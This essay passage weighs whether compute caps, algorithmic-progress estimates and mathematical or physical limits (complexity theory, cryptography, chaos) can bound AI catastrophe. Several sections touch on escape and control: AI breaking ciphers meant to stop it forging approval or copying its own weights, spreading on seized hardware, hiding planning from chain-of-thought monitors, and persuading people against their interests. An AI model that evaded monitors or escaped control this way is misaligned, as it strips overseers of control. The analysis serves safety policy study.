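Compute reliably predicts capability only while methods stay the same. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists algorithms and data alongside compute as the inputs that drive progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a quarter of what outsiders estimate for the company's GPT-4, released in 2023. The newer model is still much better at mathematics and programming.

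The record of safe use is weak evidence too, because it covers only a few years and only what people have done with these models so far. Users can later give an old model better tools or train it further. Even a perfect record would apply only to the systems that produced it, and new systems trained under the same cap will be more capable because developers will use better methods.

### Thresholds for scrutiny and caps on training

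Laws already use compute thresholds to select models for closer scrutiny, a more modest aim than preventing catastrophe. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, work to reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but may still train and sell it. If the threshold misses a model that needs scrutiny, the Commission can designate that model individually, whereas a cap meant to prevent catastrophe fails if any model below it can cause one.

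Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a cap of this second kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

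The limit on chips reinforces the limit on training. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its usual precision, and developers typically get around 40% of that during training. At that rate, sixteen hidden chips would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, so someone could cross it unnoticed. Reaching the banned range, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, would take about five years.

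Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, so they chose a low cap. Models already in public use exceed it, including gpt-oss-120B and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The cap is a quarter to a fifth of the computation used to train these models, which have so far proved tolerable. That gap is a safety margin only if the models are below the dangerous scale, and nobody can calculate how far below it they are.

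Other proposals set different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, only four of which give figures. MIRI's proposal would ban training from 10²⁴ FLOP, another from 10²⁵ and the remaining two from 10²⁷. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, so the thousandfold difference between the lowest and highest limits equals more than four years of growth. No physical quantity constrains the choice of limit in these proposals, as the size of the nucleus did in LA-602.

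### How better algorithms erode a cap

Suppose the compute needed for a given result halves every h months. After t months, a cap of C permits results that once took

C × 2^(t/h)

If the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, then after three years a training run capped at 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that originally took about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is roughly the estimate for GPT-4. MIRI's fourfold margin would last only 16 months.

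The eight-month figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted a scaling law to the results of about 230 language models and estimated how fast the compute needed for a given level of prediction error had fallen. The central estimate was a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over three years, the compute needed would fall 256-fold at the fast end of that interval and sixfold at the slow end.

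Later estimates have mostly been higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single scale of capability, inferred from their scores on many tests, and then fits

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year while k was 0.168. To get the same gain from compute alone, developers would have had to multiply their compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. An alternative analysis, which followed the models with the best algorithms at each date, gave a factor of nine, with a range of 3 to 40. Test scores also reflect the training that models receive after they are first trained to predict text, which may partly explain why these figures are higher than the 2024 one.

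Ho and colleagues' figures imply that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this gain by removing improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

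They found most of the missing gains by training models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. Its advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy level of prediction error to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated that the switch gave a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text gave another 3.7-fold gain. With smaller improvements, the total gain came to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The remaining 6.5-fold gap might come from better data, errors in the extrapolation or many small innovations they did not test.

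Algorithms that help mainly at large scale are less useful to someone whose computing power is capped, and harder for them to discover. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress. They estimate that better algorithms may have brought only a twentyfold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would do less to slow progress than this suggests. The study's calculation used a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so a developer under MIRI's cap could use nearly 80 times as much and would benefit from every gain the study describes. The cap would block only improvements that first appear at larger scales. The figures for 2023 are also extrapolated a long way, from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, and the study leaves out most of what developers have learned since.

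| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Past compute that a 10²⁴ cap matches after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 times | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 times | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| The same, alternative method | 9 times (3 to 40) | 7 × 10²⁶ (3 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁸) |

A treaty could lower the cap every year, but its drafters would need to know which of these rates to follow. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on AI algorithms instead, with interviews and whistleblowers to help detect violations. The cap would then work only as well as the research restrictions, and a few people working on an algorithm are much harder to find than a building full of chips.

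### Capability that a training cap misses

Developers can also use more compute when they run a model. The simplest way is to let it attempt a task repeatedly, which helps when the model can recognise a success, as it can when breaking into a computer system. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the probability of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

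*Reasoning models* use extra computation to write out long chains of working before they respond. Developers train them to do this largely by rewarding correct answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute, though the models cost much more to run. On that estimate, an unadjusted cap of 10²⁴ on training compute would permit capabilities that previously required 10²⁵.

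*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include the compute for later training and for use. MIRI's proposal would separately ban later training above 10²³ FLOP. This would stop large-scale retraining of existing models, but someone could still improve a published model with many smaller efforts or a better scaffold.

Developers can also get around a cap through *distillation*, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. The small model acquires much of the large one's ability for far less compute. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes a ban above 10²⁷ FLOP, would add the large model's training compute to the small one's total. To apply this rule, inspectors must know where the training data came from. That is hard to determine because text from a large model looks like any other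 text, and people have already posted a great deal of it online.

### Buffers in early company policies

AI companies once used *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, to decide when to test their models. If a new method halves the compute needed for the same result, each FLOP counts double. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, estimates the yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is about 11, which the paper rounds down to 10.

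Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold. The company aimed for tests that would give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of dangerous capabilities. This buffer was larger than the testing interval so that training could continue during testing. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, three months later, called for tests at every doubling, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

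Anthropic's buffer was the closest thing in these policies to the ratio in LA-602. It was a factor of six, which had a clear meaning and would last about nine months at tenfold growth a year. But the company had to guess how much more capable a model would become over that interval. Such a guess could fail because a single change of method, by the estimate for reasoning models, was equivalent to more than a sixfold increase in computing power.

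### Whether AI is speeding up the erosion

The estimates of algorithmic progress above come from years when people did nearly all the research. If AI now does a growing share of it, a cap on computing power may lose its effect faster than those estimates imply. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved every four months instead of every eight, it would fall by a factor of 512 in three years instead of about 23.

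In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a growth rate 1.9 times the earlier one on Anthropic's own index of test scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. When METR included models from other companies, its estimate of 1.9 fell to 1.4.

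METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

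The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024): Anthropic may have benefited late from the change in training that produced reasoning models. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled when it introduced such models in 2024, and nobody credited that to AI assistance. Anthropic's rate doubled once, about a year later. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The difference matters for a cap because a new training method raises what the cap permits by a fixed factor, whereas AI that speeds up research keeps shortening the halving time.

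Google DeepMind assessed its own work and reported the opposite of what METR found. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, states that "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though parts of the research are becoming automated while people remain involved. However, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The two statements may be compatible, because AI could be a major contributor without having measurably changed the overall pace. A safety report also deserves more weight than an interview about a company's progress. Still, the two leading companies do not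 give outsiders a single rate at which to lower a cap on computing power.

The worst case for a cap on computing power is AI research that accelerates itself on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this with two quantities. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute yields on those tasks. Better efficiency has the same effect as running more AI researchers on the same chips. Both quantities have to improve quickly for research to accelerate itself this way. If only efficiency improves, progress stalls on the tasks that still need people, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks.

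Tadepalli estimates a return for capability and another for efficiency, meaning how many times each doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates by itself if both returns are above 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both confidence intervals extend below 1. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

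Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they would need for training and experiments. A cap would restrict that compute too, so the 49% is not a forecast for a world with a cap. But the result undermines the assumption that progress must slow once the supply of chips stops growing.

### How many copies can run, and how fast

A company that can train a large model can also run many copies of it. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about 2. A cluster that trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore generate up to 30 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 3.5 million a second. That is enough for about 70,000 copies, each generating 50 tokens a second, which is about ten times as fast as most people read. The model's size cancels out of the calculation.

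Copies of a system working together may achieve more than any one of them could, so a cap on the compute in one training run does not limit what the group can do. *From AGI to ASI*, as described by the Chinese news outlet 新智元 in *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), considers 1,000 human-level systems whose number grows tenfold a year, reaching 100 million after five years. The paper argues that such a population could amount to superintelligence even if no individual system improved. This depends on how well copies can divide up work, which Cotra also considered uncertain. Freezing the hardware would leave only one of the paper's three growth factors, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, and the 1,000 systems would become about 243,000 in five years.

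Compute does give a real bound here, provided that it applies to running models as well as training them. For a known model, the number of copies multiplied by their speed cannot exceed

FLOP per second available / (2 × N)

Sixteen H100s provide at most 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so these chips cannot generate more than 80,000 tokens a second. That allows 1,600 copies at 50 tokens a second, or 160 copies running ten times as fast. Real hardware runs well below its theoretical speed, so this calculation overestimates how many copies could run. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which would allow up to 10 million copies of the same model at 50 tokens a second.

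This bound is calculated from the chips' specifications and needs no judgement about what the model can do. It limits how many break-ins a group of AI agents can attempt in a day, how quickly they can do research, and how far a system that has escaped human control can spread on the hardware it has seized. These limits might give people time to notice and respond. The bound is less useful against a catastrophe that one copy could help cause, such as the release of an engineered virus. It also applies only to the model in the calculation. If developers get the same ability from a tenth of the parameters, the same chips can run ten times as many copies.

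### Whether physics supplies a safe level

The human brain shows that a physical object can learn to do research, hack computers and plan. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of one H100, is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. At that rate, a person's first 30 years (about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds) take the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP.

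MIRI's cap happens to be the same number, but that is no reason to consider it safe. If anything, the comparison suggests that a system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could in principle learn as much as an adult. People also learn from far less text than language models do, so it is physically possible to learn much more efficiently than today's models, and algorithms may still improve a lot.

The brain's lifetime computation of about 10²⁴ FLOP also does not show that training a system with less would be harmless. A system does not need every human ability to be dangerous, and evolution may not have found the most efficient way to learn. Training might instead need more than 10²⁴ FLOP, because a newborn brain starts with a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce. Cotra estimated in 2020 that repeating that process would take around 10⁴¹ FLOP. The lifetime figure is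 also uncertain, because Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed was about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which gives between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP over 30 years.

The laws of thermodynamics set a firmer limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation, more than 200 million times as much, so the limit leaves enormous room for better hardware. If each operation erased one bit, 10²⁴ of them would need only about 3,000 joules, enough to warm a cup of water by less than three degrees. Even at a thousand bits per operation, the whole training run would use less than a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle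 use less still, and Landauer's limit is the same whether the erased bits belong to a weather forecast or to a plan for a cyberattack.

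## Mathematical and physical limits on what any system can do

Landauer's limit would hold for any computer, whatever program it ran. Mathematics and physics supply other limits of this kind, and several writers have used them to argue that even a superintelligent AI would be less powerful than people fear. A limit on every possible system is attractive because applying it takes no tests, no trust in the developer and no theory of training. The argument needs two premises, however. One is that no system can exceed a certain level at some task, and the other is that a catastrophe would require exceeding it. A theorem can establish the first premise, but the second depends on how harm comes about. (Undecidability theorems, which limit what anyone can prove about a program in advance, are more of an obstacle to people checking AI systems than to the systems themselves.)

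### A proved limit on multiplying matrices

AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. For two n-by-n matrices, the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. The lowest power that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It cannot be less than 2, because a program must produce all n² entries of the answer. By 2024, researchers had lowered the best known upper bound on the exponent to about 2.371.

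OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the company had released a method reaching 9/4 in October, and that the new paper rules out anything better. The paper also gives a minimum for every n of at least 2. Even if additions cost nothing, the number of multiplications and divisions is at least

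n^(9/4) / 2

Any exact method for multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns using arithmetic operations needs at least 500 million of them, whether a person or an AI devises it. The schoolbook method takes a trillion.

The proof works by contradiction. If some algorithm had an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could repeatedly compress a kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem gives the minimum resources those networks need. Enough rounds of compression would bring a network below that minimum, so the faster algorithm cannot exist. OpenAI also formalised the result for the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

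Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that colleagues often said they were extremely confident of this, though he never saw a strong argument for it. He was even more surprised that an AI could prove that the exponent is above 2 at all. He had expected that to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

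This bound is firmer than the one in LA-602, because no measurement could overturn it. But it only sets a minimum amount of computation for a task, and nobody has connected that minimum to a harm. Everything AI systems can do today, they do with methods slower than the limit, and Maier expects no effect on practical computing. A developer who wanted more from the same chips could train a model that needs smaller matrices, or accept approximate answers. To get a safety bound from the theorem, someone would have to show that every route to a particular catastrophe includes a matrix multiplication too large for anyone to carry out. It is hard to see how anyone could show this for an engineered pandemic.

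A November 2026 proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture rules out dramatic quantum speed-ups for determining a yes-or-no property of a vast number of random bits. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson notes that most researchers had not expected such speed-ups.

A proved limit can also be far below the true difficulty of a task. Suppose a table of ones and zeros records which of n workers can do which of n jobs. The *permanent* of the table is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that computing permanents takes more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of n. Aaronson gives Anthropic's lower bound in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). It has the form

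exp(c × (ln n)^(4/3))

where c is a constant. If c were 1, the bound for 1,000 workers would be about 500,000 operations, whereas the best known methods take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The theorem therefore leaves open whether somebody could find an enormously faster method for a table of that size.

Most hardness results concern the worst case, but a system that does harm needs to solve only the cases it encounters. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is *NP-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. In 2006, researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. Approximate solutions are often good enough, but they can also be hard to find in the worst case. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), implies that for many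 optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find approximations even slightly better than those a standard technique provides.

### Limits that people only conjecture

An NP-hard problem is guaranteed to be hard only if P ≠ NP, which nobody had proved when Aaronson wrote on 25 November. Many other supposed limits on computing depended on a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, until AI systems refuted it in October.

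The exponential time hypothesis concerns expressions built from n variables, each either true or false. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) introduces the problem as finding out whether any assignment of values makes the expression true. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps. Researchers knew faster methods, but they conjectured that the time must always grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. From this they derived lower bounds on the time needed to solve many other problems.

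Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis by giving a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, without human input, while writing 14 million tokens. An OpenAI model independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time. Every lower bound that depended on the hypothesis lost its support, though some may still be true.

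The refutation has no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm stops trying every possibility and begins to save time. Even the better of its two versions needs at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The hypothesis was about how running time grows as problems become indefinitely large, so it could be false without making any real computation faster.

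Aaronson, one of the best-known experts on P ≠ NP, had put his confidence in the conjecture at 97%. He lowered it to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, and raised it to 96% after the proof about permanents. That left a 4% chance that one of the most widely believed conjectures in computer science was false. A safety case that depended on P ≠ NP could not justify a risk estimate of one in a billion unless another argument bounded the risk if P = NP.

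### Weaknesses in the ciphers that protect the internet

Cryptography also depends on conjectures, and it can matter in practice if one is wrong. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to find the primes from their product in a reasonable time. RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on this being hard, but nobody has proved that it is. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that RSA is secure, because a cipher needs a problem that is hard for almost every randomly chosen key, and P ≠ NP concerns only the hardest cases.

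People trust such ciphers mainly because skilled codebreakers have attacked them for years and failed. This is an inability argument about codebreakers, so it weakens when better ones arrive. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and had found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected systems in use. AES scrambles data in a series of rounds, and cryptographers test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The number of rounds beyond the best attack is a kind of safety margin, but no theory predicts how quickly it will shrink.

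In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that this was the best time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers. Organisations were already replacing older public-key systems with new ones, so he expected flaws to be found before the world depended on the new systems. His argument would fail if AI undermined all the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on.

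More serious findings became public on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to *post-quantum* cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

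Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed", but posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. Both companies were also moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

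The post-quantum standards use different mathematics, and the companies said the weaknesses do not affect them. NIST (2026), the American institute that publishes those standards, assessed the results Anthropic had reported and remained confident in the standards. Replacing the older systems removes a known flaw, but the new ones also depend on problems that nobody has proved to be hard.

Developers may use ciphers to stop an AI system from forging a person's approval or copying its own parameters. A safety argument that relies on these ciphers assumes the system cannot break them, and AI models are now finding the kind of flaw that would make this assumption false.

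Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that one cipher, the *one-time pad*, keeps a message secret even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. The proof assumes that the key is random, as long as the message, secret, and never reused. In the same decade, Soviet officials reused some of their pads, so the guarantee did not apply to those messages, and American codebreakers read some of them.

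### What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

Some theorems apply to the design of today's language models. A transformer processes a text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on all the words at once. A longer text adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers, so the longest chain of steps where each depends on the one before stays the same length.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce anything a transformer does in one pass, provided the precision of the model's numbers grows only slowly as the input gets longer. Each gate in the circuit switches on when enough of its inputs are on, and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

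Eric Allender proved in 1999 that such circuits cannot compute permanents, provided that a simple program can generate the circuits, as it can for a transformer. A more everyday task is working out where each of five cups ends up after many shuffles. A transformer of fixed depth probably cannot do this in one pass for shuffle sequences of every length, but when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote, nobody had proved that the circuits cannot do it.

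The limit may matter little for sequences of ordinary length. A network could work out the combined effect of each pair of moves, then combine those results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds would cover 1,024 moves, and twenty would cover more than a million.

A model can also get around the limit by writing down intermediate steps. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a model that writes a thousand tokens makes a thousand passes in sequence. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the benefit depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input's length. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the length, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a slightly generalised transformer can follow the cups through any number of moves. If it can grow as any fixed power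 of the length, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power of the length.

These theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters, and training may never find that setting. But reasoning models already write out intermediate steps, so the limit on a single pass does not bound what they can do overall.

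The theorem may still help people who monitor AI systems. If a harmful plan takes more sequential steps than fit in one pass, the model has to write something down, which a monitor can inspect. However, the theorem does not guarantee that a person could understand the text, and nobody knows how much harmful planning would fit in a single pass.

### Chaos and the limits of prediction

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) questions the assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power. Heninger and Johnson consider a system with as much intelligence, memory and computing power as anyone likes, bound only by the laws of physics. Their main example of a limit is chaos, in which tiny differences between two starting points grow until the outcomes are unrelated.

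In a chaotic system, a small error δ₀ in the starting position typically grows as

δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(λt)

where t is time and λ is the rate of growth. If a prediction becomes useless when the error reaches a size Δ, it fails after a time

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

This is the *forecast horizon*. Because it depends on a logarithm, large improvements in measurement extend it only slightly.

In a study for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) analysed a pinball bouncing between disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce, so λ is ln 5, or 1.61 per bounce. If the prediction fails when the error reaches 2.5 centimetres, about the size of a disk, a player who knows the starting position to within a millimetre can predict two bounces. A player who knows it ten million times as precisely, to within the width of an atom (about 10⁻¹⁰ metres), can predict only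 12.

The same formula gives a rough limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. Suppose errors double every two days, and the starting error is 1% of the size that would make the forecast useless. The error reaches that size after 6.6 doublings, or about 13 days. By this formula, instruments a thousand times as precise would add another 20 days. The real gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could limit forecasts to a few weeks, however good the instruments became.

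Heninger's argument is the most similar to LA-602 of the arguments for limits on AI. It uses laws of motion and a generous assumption about how precise a player could be to derive a limit, in countable units, on how far ahead anyone can predict the ball.

### Steering without long predictions

Heninger also argued that chaos limits how well anyone can play, because a player who cannot predict what the ball will do cannot plan a strategy that works consistently.

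A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that the conclusion does not follow. Heninger's calculation describes a table with nobody playing, whereas a real player has flippers. If a player observes the ball to within ε and corrects its course at intervals of τ, the error never has time to exceed about

ε × e^(λτ)

If ε is one millimetre and the player makes a correction after every bounce, the error stays near 5 millimetres throughout the game. If the player can act only after every third bounce, the error grows to 125 millimetres and the ball is out of control. The player needs good sight and quick reactions, but never has to predict more than a bounce or two ahead.

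Chaos can even make steering easier, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. In the 1980s, NASA used the chaotic motion of a spacecraft under the pull of the Earth, the Moon and the Sun to send it to a comet with very little fuel.

Another LessWrong commenter, discussing *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, suggested that a capable system would choose plans that "do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". For example, the designer of a contagious virus does not need to know who will infect whom. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but argues that this would not stop it from outsmarting humanity. One of its examples of a chaotic system is a hard sudoku puzzle, which an ordinary laptop can solve in moments.

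A system can steer events only if it can watch what happens and act again in time. Chaos would seriously hinder a system that had one chance to intervene and needed a precise result months later, such as a particular outcome to a war. Chaos therefore makes some routes to catastrophe less likely, but others don't depend on a long chain of exact predictions.

The same distinction applies to people. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at every scale, from molecules to societies. Some things about a person are predictable long in advance, and others may be impossible for any intelligence to predict. But someone trying to persuade another person can adjust after each reply, so they need to predict only the next few sentences.

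### Forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They think much of the remaining error in forecasts comes from chance, and that trained people may already be close to the best that anyone can do.

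Researchers usually score forecasts with the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For an event whose true chance is 80%, a perfect forecaster says 80% and scores 0.16 on average, while a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.17. Chance accounts for 0.16 of both scores, so even perfect knowledge of the odds would improve the second forecaster's average by only 0.01.

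This supports Narayanan and Kapoor if political events are that random. But "true chance" here means the chance given everything that anyone could find out, and nobody knows that chance for an election. An event that looks like an even bet to experts may be almost certain to someone who has read more or reasoned better. Their ceiling is therefore a conjecture about how much useful information people have missed.

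In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that uses questions whose answers are not yet known. *Superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of prediction, scored 0.081 after an adjustment for difficulty, where lower is better. The best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. At a steady rate of improvement, models would match the superforecasters around November 2026 (95% confidence interval December 2025 to January 2028). GPT-4.5 dates from February 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so its score is weak evidence of what AI can do now. A clear and lasting lead over the best human teams would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's ceiling, but matching the superforecasters would not.

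The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to them. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz for money while either a human, who could earn bonuses for succeeding, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards particular answers. People followed the model's advice about 8 percentage points more often than the humans' advice. The model was also better at steering people towards wrong answers, which cost them money, though the sums were small and the human persuaders were not trained professionals.

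Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom on political questions. Additional training made models up to about 50% more persuasive, so their ordinary versions had not reached a limit on persuasiveness. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These experiments measured changes in stated opinions, and persuading someone to hand over a password or release a pathogen is much harder.

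Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, trained people can already do serious damage through persuasion. Fraudsters get past bank security by talking to employees, and cult leaders have persuaded followers to kill. If a system were only as persuasive as a skilled fraudster who succeeds with one person in a thousand, and it talked to a million people, about a thousand would do what it asked. A human-level ceiling on persuasiveness would not limit the number of conversations, though the limit on computing power from the previous section would.

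### RAND's attempt to rule out extinction

Physical limits could still provide a bound if they made the worst outcomes impossible. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined this possibility for RAND in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They started from the hypothesis that AI could not conclusively threaten humanity with extinction, and looked for counterexamples involving nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate.

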